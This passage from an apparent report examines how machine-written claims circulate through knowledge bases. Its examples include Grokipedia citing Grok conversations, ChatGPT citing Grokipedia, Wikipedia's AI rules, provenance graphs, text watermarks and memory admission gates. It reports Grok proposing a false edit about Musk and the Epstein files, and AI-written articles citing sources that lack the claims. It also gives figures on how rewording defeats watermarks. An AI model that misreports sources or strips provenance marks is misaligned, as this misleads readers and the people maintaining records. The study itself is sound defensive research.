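In knowledge bases that people actually use, researchers have to piece the loop together from whatever someone happened to notice, whereas in an experiment they introduce the error themselves and log each step. A complete case has four steps: a machine writes a source, another system retrieves it, that system repeats what it found, and the repeated statement enters a new source that later systems can retrieve. Public cases usually show two or three of these. Even a complete case does little harm if the statement is true, so someone also has to check whether it is.

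### Circular citation before language models

People created this kind of loop long before language models could. According to *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025), Dalby documented cases in 2009 in which someone added invented information to Wikipedia, mainstream media repeated it, and Wikipedia later cited those reports as verification. Many people call this citogenesis, a word from the webcomic *xkcd*.

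Wikipedia's public edit history makes it possible to prove such cases. If a claim appeared on Wikipedia a month before the newspaper article that is now cited to support it, the newspaper may well have taken it from there. Readers couldn't tell this from the article alone unless the journalist named Wikipedia, just as readers of the shop's customer guide can't tell that its 14-day figure came from the ticket agent's page.

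### An encyclopedia that cites its own model

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). It opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis copied almost all of them within days and compared them with Wikipedia in *What did Elon change?* (2025).

Much of Grokipedia's text came from Wikipedia. A notice acknowledged this on 56 percent of the articles, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to their Wikipedia counterparts. The articles without a notice averaged 0.77, but some of them also contained copied passages. One of these, on an Indian power station, reproduced Wikipedia's text, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's references were to Wikipedia or its sister sites. An agent that finds the same statement in both encyclopedias may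 therefore count one source as two, as the shop's chat agent did.

PolitiFact found that where Grokipedia's wording differed from Wikipedia's, the text Grok had added lacked references, cited sources that didn't support it, or contained misleading or opinionated claims.

Grokipedia's references included 1,050 links to conversations with Grok that users of X, Musk's social network, had published, and another 232 links to Grok's own account on X. In one conversation, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. Grokipedia's article on Verhofstadt repeated Grok's claim about the aftermath of a 1999 food contamination scandal and cited the conversation as its source. Triedman and Mantzarlis call this "LLM auto-citogenesis".

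The Verhofstadt article comes close to showing all four links, although the models involved all belong to one family. Grok wrote the source, Grokipedia's model retrieved and repeated it, and the resulting article is a new source that chatbots can find. Triedman and Mantzarlis don't report that the claim was false. The clearer fault is that Grokipedia used a chatbot's answer as evidence at all. That answer ended with a note that some of its findings were solid and others "speculative", but the sentence in the encyclopedia omits this warning. References of this kind were also rare, at roughly one in 35,000.

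Grok wrote Grokipedia's articles and later became their main editor. Readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides which to accept. By early 2026, it was also making more than three-quarters of the suggestions, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of those from people, so it didn't obviously favor its own, though the two groups may have differed in quality.

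A model that reviews its own edits can miss false ones, and Grok has proposed some. On 31 January 2026, it suggested adding to the article on Musk that he had never been mentioned in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, although a batch of files released the day before had mentioned him several times. Columbia Journalism Review doesn't report whether the suggestion was accepted, so the false claim may not have been published.

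### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

In January 2026, the Guardian put more than a dozen questions to GPT-5.2, then the latest model behind ChatGPT, and the model cited Grokipedia nine times. Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*, a reprint of the Guardian's report, lists subjects including salaries in Iran's Basij paramilitary force and the life of Richard Evans, a historian who testified against the Holocaust denier David Irving. Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here* reports similar citations from its own test with similar questions.

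ChatGPT didn't cite Grokipedia on subjects where the site's errors were widely known, such as HIV/AIDS and the attack on the US Capitol. But Dataconomy reports that it did repeat claims about Evans that the Guardian had already debunked. The test therefore shows three links: a machine wrote a false statement, and another company's system retrieved it and repeated it. The fourth link is missing because the answers went to journalists testing the system. The journalists also chose the questions, so the nine citations don't measure how often this happens to ordinary users.

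OpenAI told the Guardian that ChatGPT clearly shows which sources informed a response. This helps a reader who knows what Grokipedia is, but less so if an agent saves the answer to a knowledge base without the citation.

Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing data, has counted citations on a larger scale. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in more than 263,000 of its responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 2 percent, according to a report by The Verge quoted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* reports that ChatGPT cited English-language Wikipedia about 2.9 million times in the same sample.

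The citations covered roughly 95,000 Grokipedia pages, and each page was cited in fewer than three responses on average. This fits the Guardian's observation that the site appeared mostly in responses about obscure subjects. On those subjects, there are few other pages to retrieve, and a model has learned little that would contradict an error.

Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, published a second Ahrefs count that covered several AI systems.

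| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 3.7 million | 738,000 | 5 |
| Monthly visits from search engines | 2.1 billion | 1.3 million | 1,615 |
| Citations by AI systems | 24.9 million | 356,000 | 70 |

For each visit from a search engine, AI systems cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. AI systems can therefore cite a site often even when few people read it, which leaves few people to report its mistakes. But these figures only count citations, and most of the cited statements may have been correct.

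The 2 percent figure describes early 2026 and may be too high now. Stan Ventures, a search-marketing agency, reports that Grokipedia's monthly visits from search fell from 1.16 million in February to below 210,000 in April. Chatbots that find pages through search engines probably cited it less too.

Grokipedia also stopped changing for several months. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions on those edits after late April. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the article text. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting for review. Some would only have added a mention of SpaceX's stock market listing in June, which the article on the company still lacked.

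A store that nobody edits gains no new errors, but it keeps its old ones, and its accurate statements go out of date. AI systems can keep citing it. In this case, the freeze also removed the only way for people to request corrections to inaccurate biographies of themselves.

Grokipedia's edit log was unreliable too. After an apparent mass rewrite on 14 March, many suggestions it had listed as accepted appeared as rejected, because the passages they referred to had been changed or removed. Nine of the ten edits made to the article on the actress Prunella Scales in the site's first week now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include them. Anyone using the log to find out when a false statement entered Grokipedia could easily get the wrong answer.

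Editing has since resumed, according to a 1 October report on Grokipedia's redesign by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026). A month later, Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, still found many errors but also found the AI good at uncovering details from obscure parts of the internet. That ability is an advantage of a machine-written encyclopedia, but it also lets claims from obscure and unreliable pages reach a more prominent one.

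### Machine-written pages among ChatGPT's references

Grokipedia is easy to study because it is known to be machine-written. Most machine-written pages are not labeled, so researchers have to estimate their number with detectors. Druck and Smith ran the detector GPTZero on web pages that ChatGPT had cited, which they used in their simulations of RAG collapse. They collected the pages in January 2026 and again in June. The table shows the percentage that GPTZero classed as machine-written.

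| Type of question | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity (things to compare) | 41.1 | 45.8 |
| Editorial (advice) | 20.6 | 27.5 |
| All | 38.9 | 42.7 |

The overall share depends heavily on the choice of questions. Marketers compete to have their products named in answers to entity questions, so they have a reason to publish many cheap articles on those subjects. More than 80 percent of the June references came from entity questions. If the two types had contributed equally, the overall share would have been about 37 percent. Druck and Smith did not include factual questions, for which the share could be different again.

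The detector also matters. If it flags a fraction r of pages, catches a fraction s of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags a fraction f of the human-written ones, the true share is

(r − f) / (s − f)

If GPTZero caught 95 percent of machine-written pages and wrongly flagged 10 percent of human-written ones, the true share in June would be 38 percent instead of 42.7. Errors of this size would change the figure less than the choice of questions does. Druck and Smith also counted pages that GPTZero labelled "Mixed", so the total includes articles that a person wrote with some AI help.

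These figures are not directly comparable with Visokay and colleagues' estimate that 24 percent of crawlable pages contained AI text in August 2026. That estimate corrects for detector errors and covers the whole crawlable web, including many pages that would never answer a question about restaurants. Testing whether ChatGPT favours machine-written pages would require knowing their share among all pages that could have answered the same questions.

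The study shows the first two of the four links on a large scale, and the citations suggest that ChatGPT repeated at least some of what it read. The study doesn't show which model wrote the pages or whether they were accurate. Some of the references may be ChatGPT's own earlier answers in the form of articles, but GPTZero can't identify them.

### Wikipedia's experience

*Can we cite Wikipedia?* reports a 2024 estimate that more than 5 percent of new Wikipedia articles contained passages probably written by AI, and that these articles were often biased or of lower quality.

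The best account of what goes wrong is *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) by Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new editors. Wiki Education says it trains about 19 percent of new active editors on English-language Wikipedia. It checked 3,078 articles with Pangram, an AI-text detector, which flagged 178 of them, or about 6 percent. About half of its staff then spent a month comparing the flagged articles with their cited sources.

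More than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification. They contained plausible sentences that cited real, relevant sources, but the sources didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every sentence with a citation had this problem. Wiki Education points out that nobody can tell from the cited source whether such a sentence is true.

A misleading reference can do more damage in a loop than no reference, because an agent or a hurried editor may take it as a sign that someone has checked the claim. Human editors also misreport sources, so the two-thirds figure would be more informative alongside the rate for articles that Pangram didn't flag. The articles came from new Wikipedia editors, and experienced editors may use language models more carefully.

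Wiki Education now emails its participants when Pangram flags their text as AI-generated. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) explains that the organization treats a flag as a reason to examine the text, not as proof that a machine wrote it. This seems sensible, since an unsupported sentence needs correcting whether a person or a model wrote it.

On 20 March 2026, English-language Wikipedia adopted stricter rules on editors' use of AI. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) explains that the earlier guideline had only barred editors from using AI to write new articles from scratch. The new policy prohibits them from using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2.

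Practice Source's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* lists translation and minor copy edits as the policy's two exceptions. Editors must review any copy edits to their own writing, and the model may not add content. The German-language edition had adopted a broad ban in February with a majority of almost two-thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The German ban also allows machine translation. Both bans are difficult to enforce because some people naturally write like a language model.

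Translation is a significant exception, because a model can add things as it translates. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes problems with the work of Open Knowledge Association (OKA) translators, who use language models. Wikipedia's editors decided to block any OKA translator who receives four warnings within six months for content that fails verification, rather than ban OKA's translations altogether. The rule penalizes errors rather than the use of language models, but it relies on other editors to read the sources and notice the errors.

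Smaller editions of Wikipedia have fewer people to do this, and some consist largely of automatically generated text. Programs were writing Wikipedia articles long before today's language models, and the first ones turned US census results into articles. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that programs generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. One user generated over a million articles for the Egyptian Arabic edition, and their quality is disputed.

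These editions could become part of a training loop. If developers train a translation system on an edition full of bad machine translations, the system may learn the mistakes, and editors may then use it to translate more articles. The risk is greater for a language with little other text online, because there is less good writing to outweigh the bad. But the counts of automatic articles are evidence only for the first step, that software has added articles to these editions. A program that copies population figures from a census is also less likely to introduce errors than a model that translates whole articles.

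### Journals and newspapers

A machine-written claim gains authority when a journal or newspaper publishes it. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* describes two journal articles that passed review with traces of a chatbot's reply still in them. One included an apology for having no access to patient data, "as I am an AI language model". The publisher now marks both articles as removed.

Both articles contained obvious signs of machine writing. A machine-written paper without a leftover chatbot apology would be much harder to spot, and other authors could go on citing it. The two cases show that a chatbot's text can enter the scientific record, but they don't show that a chatbot later retrieved it or that anyone repeated a false claim from it.

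AI-generated text can also enter knowledge bases through newspapers. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit by Russell and colleagues of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. About 9 percent showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers. Many of these articles may be accurate, and some reporters may have used AI only to tidy their prose.

Wikipedia's new rules cover the text that its editors write, not the newspapers and journals they cite. If a local newspaper printed a chatbot's mistake, an editor could add it to Wikipedia in good faith and cite the newspaper. Chatbots that read Wikipedia would then find the mistake supported by a citation it didn't have at the start. Dalby described the same route in 2009, but for claims made up by a person rather than a machine.

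None of the cases described here shows one false claim going through the whole loop. Complete cases are hard to find on the web because outsiders can't see what a chatbot retrieved for most of its users, and people who publish its answers may not say that they came from a chatbot.

### Company stores

There is little public evidence about company knowledge bases because outsiders can't copy a company's wiki and count its references, as they can with a public encyclopedia. Atlassian and Zendesk don't trace an error from one page to the next in their accounts of their products. The measured contamination rates come from experiments, such as Yang, Li and colleagues' tests of agents that work with hospital databases and Slack.

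A lack of published incidents would be weak evidence that they are rare. In the hospital tests, the agent's failures almost always looked like ordinary answers, so a user might not have noticed them. An employee who finds a wrong page may correct it without learning that an agent wrote it or that other pages repeat it. A company that traces how the error began and spread has little to gain from publishing an account of its mistakes.

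Companies, however, can find complete cases more easily than outside researchers, because they can log searches as well as edits. If the shop discovered that its 14-day page was wrong, the search log would show which agents had retrieved the page, and the version history would show what they wrote afterwards. If the guide agent retrieved the page at 10:00 and saved a guide with the same figure at 10:05, the shop would have a record of all four links. It still couldn't be certain that the figure came from that page if the same search had returned another page that also gave 14 days.

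## Recording where a statement came from

A company that logs searches and edits can work out how an error spread, but only after someone notices the error. An agent that finds five matching pages needs to know where they came from before it relies on them. A knowledge base can save provenance with each record, meaning who or what produced the statement, when, and from which sources. Margalit and colleagues call it "provenance collapse" when nobody can trace a retrieved fact to its origin.

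### What to save with each record

The table shows what the shop could have saved with the ticket agent's page and with the customer guide.

| Field | Ticket agent's page | Customer guide |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Ticket agent (model and version) | Guide agent (model and version) |
| Time | 2 March, 10:00 | 9 March, 15:20 |
| Task | Close a support case | Write a guide for customers |
| Sources read | The support case | Ticket agent's page, a page on postage |
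| Parent records | None | Ticket agent's page, version 1 |
| Scope | Not stated | Not stated |
| Checked by | Nobody | Nobody |

A parent record is one that supplied the statement, while the sources read include everything the agent opened. Scope is the set of cases the statement applies to, such as sale items. The version number matters because someone may later correct the ticket agent's page, and the guide would still contain the old figure.

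The store's software should fill in the first four fields from its own logs, because a model asked what it read may leave things out or make them up. Parent records and scope are less reliable because they depend on the agent's account of its own work. Even the blanks in this table would have been useful, because the chat agent could have seen from them that the 14-day figure had no source, no stated scope and no check.

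### Derivation graphs

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for such records in 2013. The model, called PROV, has three basic elements. An entity is a thing with a history, such as one version of a wiki page. An activity is something that happens over time, such as writing a guide. An agent is whoever or whatever bears responsibility for an activity, so in PROV the word covers people and organisations as well as software. Standard relations connect the three:

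- customer guide → wasGeneratedBy → writing task
- writing task → used → ticket agent's page, page on postage
- customer guide → wasDerivedFrom → ticket agent's page
- customer guide → wasAttributedTo → guide agent

PROV separates use from derivation. The writing task used the page on postage, but the refund period didn't come from it.

The derivation links form a graph in which each record points to its parents. If each version of a page is a separate entity, the graph has no cycles, even when pages copy one another. For example, if an agent "repairs" the wiki page using the customer guide, version 2 of the page derives from the guide, and the guide derives from version 1, so the chain still ends at version 1.

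To count the sources behind a set of pages, an agent or a program can follow the links back to the records that have no parents, called origins. The set of origins O(r) of a record r is

O(r) = {r} if r has no parents

O(r) = the union of O(p) over all parents p, if it has some

Suppose that five of the shop's wiki pages now give the refund period as 14 days.

| Page | Parents | Origins |
|---|---|---|
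| 1. Ticket agent's page | None | 1 |
| 2. Customer guide | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Chat agent's note that two sources agree | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 4. List of common questions | 2 | 1 |
| 5. Training sheet for new staff | 3, 4 | 1 |

All five pages lead back to page 1, so they should count as one source. It is also a poor source, because the support case doesn't state the shop's general refund period. If a sixth page gives 30 days based on the terms of sale, the agent should compare the two origins instead of counting pages. The terms of sale are the better origin.

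Counting origins can still overstate the evidence. Suppose three customers' emails mention 14 days, an agent summarises the emails, and five pages derive from the summary. The pages have three origins, but if the summary left out that all three customers had bought sale items, all five pages are wrong. A more cautious count is the smallest number of records whose removal would break every chain from the pages to their origins. Here, removing the summary breaks every chain, so the count is one. Even this count doesn't account for errors whose common cause isn't recorded in any link, such as two agents on the same model making the same mistake separately.

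Links between whole pages can also be too coarse. If the customer guide takes its delivery times from the warehouse's records, page-level links make the warehouse look like a second origin of the 14-day figure. Recording parents for each statement avoids this but takes more work. A company might do it only for statements that agents act on, such as prices and time limits.

### Where the trace breaks

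A link from a statement to its source survives paraphrase if the store saves it when the statement is written, but often doesn't if someone reconstructs it later from similar wording. A program looking for copies has to recognise, for example, that "up to two weeks" means the same as "within 14 days".

When a model merges 40 records into one lesson, the store can list all 40 as parents, but the list doesn't show which record supplied a particular claim. If the store then deletes the 40 records, the links no longer point to anything. A memory service such as Spark, which treats a restatement as support for an existing entry, needs to keep the supporting records and their parents as well as a count of the supporting records. Otherwise a later reader can't tell whether the agents that wrote those records had read one another's work.

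Text can also leave the store and come back. An employee reads the customer guide and mentions the 14-day period in an email, and another agent saves the email as new evidence. The email has no recorded parents, so it looks like a second origin. The same thing happens if the shop publishes the guide and an agent later finds it on the web. A store can limit the damage by marking outside text "parents unknown" instead of "no parents", and by not counting it as independent until someone has traced its source.

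A false citation can be worse than a missing one. An agent might copy a 14-day refund period from the wiki but cite the terms of sale, because refund periods usually appear there. The graph then connects a wrong figure to the shop's most trusted document. Wiki Education found this kind of error in most of the AI-flagged Wikipedia articles it checked.

Logs help show where the figure came from if the agent never opened the terms of sale. If it opened both the terms and the wiki page, someone has to compare the figure with the terms, or rerun the task without the wiki page and see whether the figure changes. Some statements come from the model's training and have no record to link to.

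### A test of one commercial service

Margalit and colleagues tested how well a memory service called MemClaw manages records shared by groups of agents, which they call fleets. In their design, each write has an author, content, a time, provenance and a scope, meaning who may read the record. The tests covered provenance, time, propagation and scope.

To test provenance, the test program wrote 50 chains of four records. Each chain described an invented incident, from the first observation to a check that the fix had worked, and each record after the first named its parent. The program followed every chain from end to beginning and found the correct writer at every step. A step typically took about 0.3 seconds. Earlier runs had lost some chains because the service rejects writes that arrive faster than ten per second.

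This shows that the service stores links and returns them correctly, but not that agents would supply the right links, because the test program supplied them. No record had more than one parent, so the test didn't cover merging, which is one of the harder cases.

To test how the service handled time, the program wrote 200 pairs of contradictory facts. The service accepted both halves of 90 pairs, and in all 90 it marked the older record as outdated within about six seconds. It rejected 206 of the 400 writes as duplicates, partly because the program's wording was repetitive. Marking the older record as outdated is right when a fact has changed, but not when the newer record is a mistake. Under this rule, the ticket agent's 14-day page would have caused the service to mark a correct 30-day page from the month before as outdated.

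Facts written for one fleet propagated to other members of that fleet in 117 of 120 tests, and to outsiders in none of 80. New records typically became searchable in about a second, so a new mistake would be available to the other agents just as quickly.

In the scope test, 72 of 164 searches (44 percent) returned a record that the searching agent had no right to see, which is hard to reconcile with the clean result for propagation. An agent could also open another fleet's record directly if it had the record's identifier. The service's operators fixed the direct-access flaw the next day, and all 36 new attempts to open records this way failed.

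Access limits can keep an agent from tracing a statement to its source. If the chat agent isn't allowed to open the legal folder, it can't follow a link to the terms of sale. The store could still show the agent that the link exists and that someone with access has checked it.

Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that they built both MemClaw and the test program, and that they did not compare MemClaw with any other service. They report MemClaw's failures prominently, which makes the good results easier to believe, but an independent test would be stronger evidence.

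### Why "written by AI" may be a weak mark

Provenance can improve an agent's answers only if the agent uses it and a record's origin helps predict its accuracy. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen and colleagues tested this by marking the source of each record in their experimental stores. They made three predictions beforehand and required each to hold in at least four of the five models.

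As Chen and colleagues had predicted, marking did no harm in stores that began mostly true. But it didn't reliably make models less likely to copy false records or reduce the number of mostly false stores that ended captured. Chen and colleagues conclude that marks change outcomes only when they correlate with truth. In this experiment the marks didn't, because the agent's own records were about as accurate as the material it had read allowed.

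The starting conditions help explain this. In the mostly false stores, a reader that ignored everything the agent had added would have had only the original records, most of which were wrong. Ignoring the agent's additions would have helped in a store whose original records were mostly correct.

The evidence for a general rule is limited because the main comparison used only three runs per model. The effect of a mark did not rise steadily in any of the five models as the mark followed the truth more closely.

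How much any label helps a reader judge a page depends on how much the error rate differs between pages with and without it. Suppose agents wrote half of a wiki's pages, and 12 percent of their pages are false, compared with 8 percent of the pages people wrote. A reader who knows nothing about a page should estimate a 10 percent chance that it is false. Learning that an agent wrote it raises the estimate only to 12 percent. Now suppose someone has checked half of the pages against original documents, and 1 percent of the checked pages and 19 percent of the others are false. The overall rate is again 10 percent, but learning that a page was checked lowers the estimate to 1 percent.

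Distrusting pages labeled as machine-written can even mean favoring less accurate ones. In Yu and colleagues' simulation of pages written to rank well in searches, the machine-written pages were correct more often than the originals.

A statement can also be marked with a count of its independent origins. Unlike an authorship label, this count directly addresses double counting, but it doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the page.

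Chen and colleagues advise companies to measure whether a store needs provenance before paying for it. They calculate that four of the five models needed none, because on average these models wrote a smaller share of false records than they read. This is not very reassuring, because most runs with those models still ended captured when most of the store's records were false at the start.

### Watermarks, signed metadata and detectors

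A knowledge base can record which account added a page, but not how someone produced a web article or a pasted email. Marks that stay with the text when it is copied could help. Several AI companies introduced or extended such marks in 2026, largely because of EU law.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the usual method of watermarking text. A model often has several equally suitable next words and chooses among them at random. In watermarked text, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice. Readers see no difference, but anyone with the key can test whether the choices fit it.

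The test needs a fairly long text. In an example from *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a sentence about the weather could equally well end in "warm" or "cold", and the key raises the probability of one of them to 70 percent. With 20 such choices, a marked text will match the key about 14 times on average, but an unmarked text will match it at least that often about 6 percent of the time. With 100 choices, a marked text will match 70 times on average and an unmarked one 50 times, and an unmarked text will almost never reach 70 by chance.

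OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports the company's results for a target false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The detector found the mark in about 80 percent of 200-token psychology passages and about 95 percent of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where there is less choice of words.

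Editing weakens the mark quickly. 樊 reports that in one set of 400-token texts, replacing 10 percent of the words with synonyms lowered detection from 92 to 66 percent, and replacing 25 percent lowered it to 17 percent. One likely reason is that each word choice depends on the words before it. If it depends on the previous four, for example, changing a quarter of the words at random leaves only 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent, of the choices intact.

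Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, reports detection rates of 91 to 95 percent with 0.1 percent false alarms. A low false-alarm rate matters when most of the text has no mark. Suppose a company tests 10,000 passages, 1,000 of which originally had a mark. At 80 percent detection and 1 percent false alarms, it flags 800 marked passages and 90 unmarked ones. If rewording has reduced detection to 17 percent, it flags 170 of the originally marked passages and the same 90 unmarked ones, so about a third of the flags are wrong.

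The statements that cause trouble in a knowledge base are often the hardest to watermark because they are short and factual, like "Refunds within 14 days." Anthropic explains that its watermark is sparser in factual passages and works poorly on short ones.

A watermark is also attached to a text's wording rather than to the statement it makes. If Claude translates a lawyer's correct page, the translation carries a mark, but a chatbot's mistake may carry none after an employee rewords it. Anthropic warns that Claude may only have proofread, translated or summarised a marked text whose ideas came from somewhere else.

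OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies "with significant limitations". An OpenAI help page on its existing image and audio marks says they are "not a guarantee that content is accurate". Likewise, a text watermark may show that a model probably wrote "14 days", but not whether customers really have 14 days.

For now, few companies could screen a store this way. OpenAI adds its watermark by default only in the EU, although business customers elsewhere can switch it on. Only approved organisations can use its text detector. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide and is gradually expanding access to its detector. That detector detects only Claude's watermark, so screening text from several models would require several detectors.

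Signed metadata can hold more information than a watermark. Under the open standard C2PA, a file carries a signed statement that can name the issuer, the model and the time of creation. The signature makes tampering detectable, but OpenAI acknowledges that uploads, format changes and screenshots can remove the whole statement. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, warns that a missing signal doesn't prove a person made the content, and that a detected signal doesn't give a complete history. Metadata is also of little use for a sentence that someone copies into a wiki, because the metadata stays with the original file.

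AI-text detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero classify text by typical features of machine-written prose, so they don't need a watermark key and can flag text from models that have no watermark. They don't measure whether a statement is true, since true and false statements can have the same style.

### The EU's duty to mark AI-generated content

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form that makes it detectable as artificial. Anthropic, one of about 190 signatories to a code of practice on how to comply, notes that its models launched before that date have a transition period.

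The duty does not cover standard editing such as grammar correction, according to The Next Web (2026), though Anthropic applies its watermark to such edits too. An edit that only corrects a few commas may contain too little new text for the watermark to be detectable.

Separate labelling rules cover AI-generated text on matters of public interest, such as politics and health. CEPA, a policy institute, reports that these rules exempt content that has had genuine human review or editorial control. An unlabelled article may therefore be machine-written. The United States has no federal requirement to watermark AI-generated content.

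The EU's marking duty covers how text was made but not where its claims came from. If a provider complied by marking the shop's customer guide as machine-written, a reader would still not know that the refund period came from a single unsupported page.

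## Checking, quarantining and withdrawing agent-written records

Provenance records can show that five pages lead back to one weak source, but they don't remove the pages. A company can act before a record enters the store, while it waits for approval, when a search returns it, or after someone finds that it is wrong. The evidence for some of these controls is thin. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents' persistent memory and found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or repairing it.

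### Checking a record against its source

An admission check tests a new record before other agents can retrieve it. *ConsistencyGate* does this by asking a language model how strongly the source text supports the record. The source can be a conversation, a document or the output of a tool. The model gives a score between 0 and 1, normally five times, and the gate takes the average:

p = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5

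The store admits the record if p is at least 0.7.

Suppose the ticket agent's support case was about a coat from the sale. The agent's sentence, "Customers have 14 days to ask for a refund", leaves out the sale condition. If the model scored it 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the average would be 0.5 and the gate would reject it. The gate would probably admit "Customers have 14 days to return sale items". A check like this can stop guesses and statements that drop a condition.

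The researchers tested the gate on three sets of facts, half of which they had made false:

- MemContam has 1,000 correct and 1,000 false statements about five short invented texts, including a recipe and a spacecraft log.
- LoCoMo-Contam has 50 pairs of statements from ten long conversations. One statement in each pair is correct, and the other has one changed detail, such as a move from Germany instead of Sweden.
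- MSC-Contam has 41 similar pairs from 20 shorter conversations.

The table shows results with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The answer score measures how many words the model's answers share with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test set | False share of admitted facts, no gate → gate (percent) | Correct facts admitted by the gate (percent) | Answer score, no gate → gate |
|---|---|---|---|
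| MemContam | 50 → 1.2 | 100 | 0.474 → 0.840 |
| LoCoMo-Contam | 50 → 34.1 | 58 | 0.227 → 0.230 |
| MSC-Contam | 50 → 36.7 | 93 | 0.338 → 0.356 |

MemContam was an easy test because the source texts stated every correct fact outright, and the method for making false statements could fall back on adding the words "which is incorrect". The researchers treat this result as an upper bound.

The answer scores on the two conversation sets are weak evidence about the gate, because the researchers had already put the correct facts into memory, where the model could find them whatever the gate did. On MSC-Contam, a gate that admitted facts at random scored 0.357, about the same as the real gate.

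The false share is a better measure, and it fell by only about a third on LoCoMo-Contam and a quarter on MSC-Contam. With equal numbers of correct and false candidates, the figures imply that the gate admitted about 30 percent of the false facts on the first set and 54 percent on the second. Some of these were harmless. In one case, the changed detail was the date of a dance class, but the record that reached the gate contained only the fact that two people had attended a class together.

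The check takes about a third of a second per fact. A more serious drawback is that the gate rejects correct facts. On LoCoMo-Contam, it rejected 42 percent of them, often because the conversation only implied the fact or spread it over several turns. The memory in the test already held a copy of each rejected fact, but a company would lose it. The loss may not always matter much. On the original LoCoMo conversations, which have no planted errors, the gate lowered the answer score only from 0.271 to 0.267, although with a Llama 4 model the score fell from 0.239 to 0.202.

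Asking the model more often hardly helps. On MemContam, going from one question to ten lowered the false share only from 6.9 to 5.6 percent, probably because a model that misreads a source once tends to misread it again. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 instead lowered the share to 1.2 percent.

The gate tests whether the source supports a record, so it can't catch an error in the source itself. If a customer's email gives the wrong refund period and the agent reports it faithfully, the record passes.

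The same weakness lets copies through. The guide agent's source is the ticket agent's page, which fully supports the figure of 14 days. To stop the copy, the check would have to follow the page's parent links back to an original document and compare the guide with that document.

### Checking a record against the store

Another kind of gate compares a new record with what the store already contains. Chen and colleagues added one to the stores of invented facts they used to measure copy rates. The agent retrieved eight records and answered as before, but the system saved the answer only if it agreed with the majority of those eight.

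The researchers predicted that the gate would help stores that began mostly true and harm stores that began mostly false. Both predictions held for all five models. They then ran three of the models on seven new topics, starting with stores that were 90 percent false. Without the gate, the stores ended up 73, 75 and 93 percent false on average for the three models. With the gate, all three averages were above 99.3 percent.

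The gate did this by blocking recovery. When only one of ten records is true, the majority of any eight is false, so the gate rejects every true answer. At the copy rates Chen and colleagues measured, an agent would give the true figure only two or three times in 150 steps if the store never kept those answers. Without the gate, the first such answer doubles the number of true records and can start a recovery. In a store with one false record in ten, the same rule keeps out every new false record.

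These results are compatible with those of *ConsistencyGate*, because the gates checked records against different material. ConsistencyGate is designed to check them against the source text, and it did so in the MemContam test. In the two conversation tests, it checked for support in the agent's memory, which held the correct version of every test fact. That amounts to checking against a mostly true store, which Chen and colleagues also found beneficial. If the memory had been mostly false, ConsistencyGate would probably have rejected corrections too, but the researchers didn't test this.

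Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their gate is simpler than real ones. They mention a system that weighs a record's likely usefulness, factual confidence, novelty, recency and type. Most of these criteria can't distinguish a false refund period from the correct one.

At the shop, a check that compared new pages with the wiki would work well while most refund pages listed 30 days. Once five pages listed 14 days, the check would reject the legal team's correction.

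### When to spend a limited number of checks

A person who compares a page with the terms of sale brings in evidence from outside the loop, but few companies can pay someone to check every page. Chen and colleagues tested when adding a fixed number of verified records helps most. The stores again began with nine in ten records false, and the agent wrote for 150 steps. The researchers added 15 records they knew to be true, all at the start, at even intervals, or all at the end.

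At least half of the store was false at the end of 20 percent of runs when the verified records came at the start, 33 percent when they were evenly spaced, and 40 percent when they came at the end. Without verified records, the rate was 47 percent. The table includes two other budgets.

| Verified records added | All at the start | At even intervals | All at the end |
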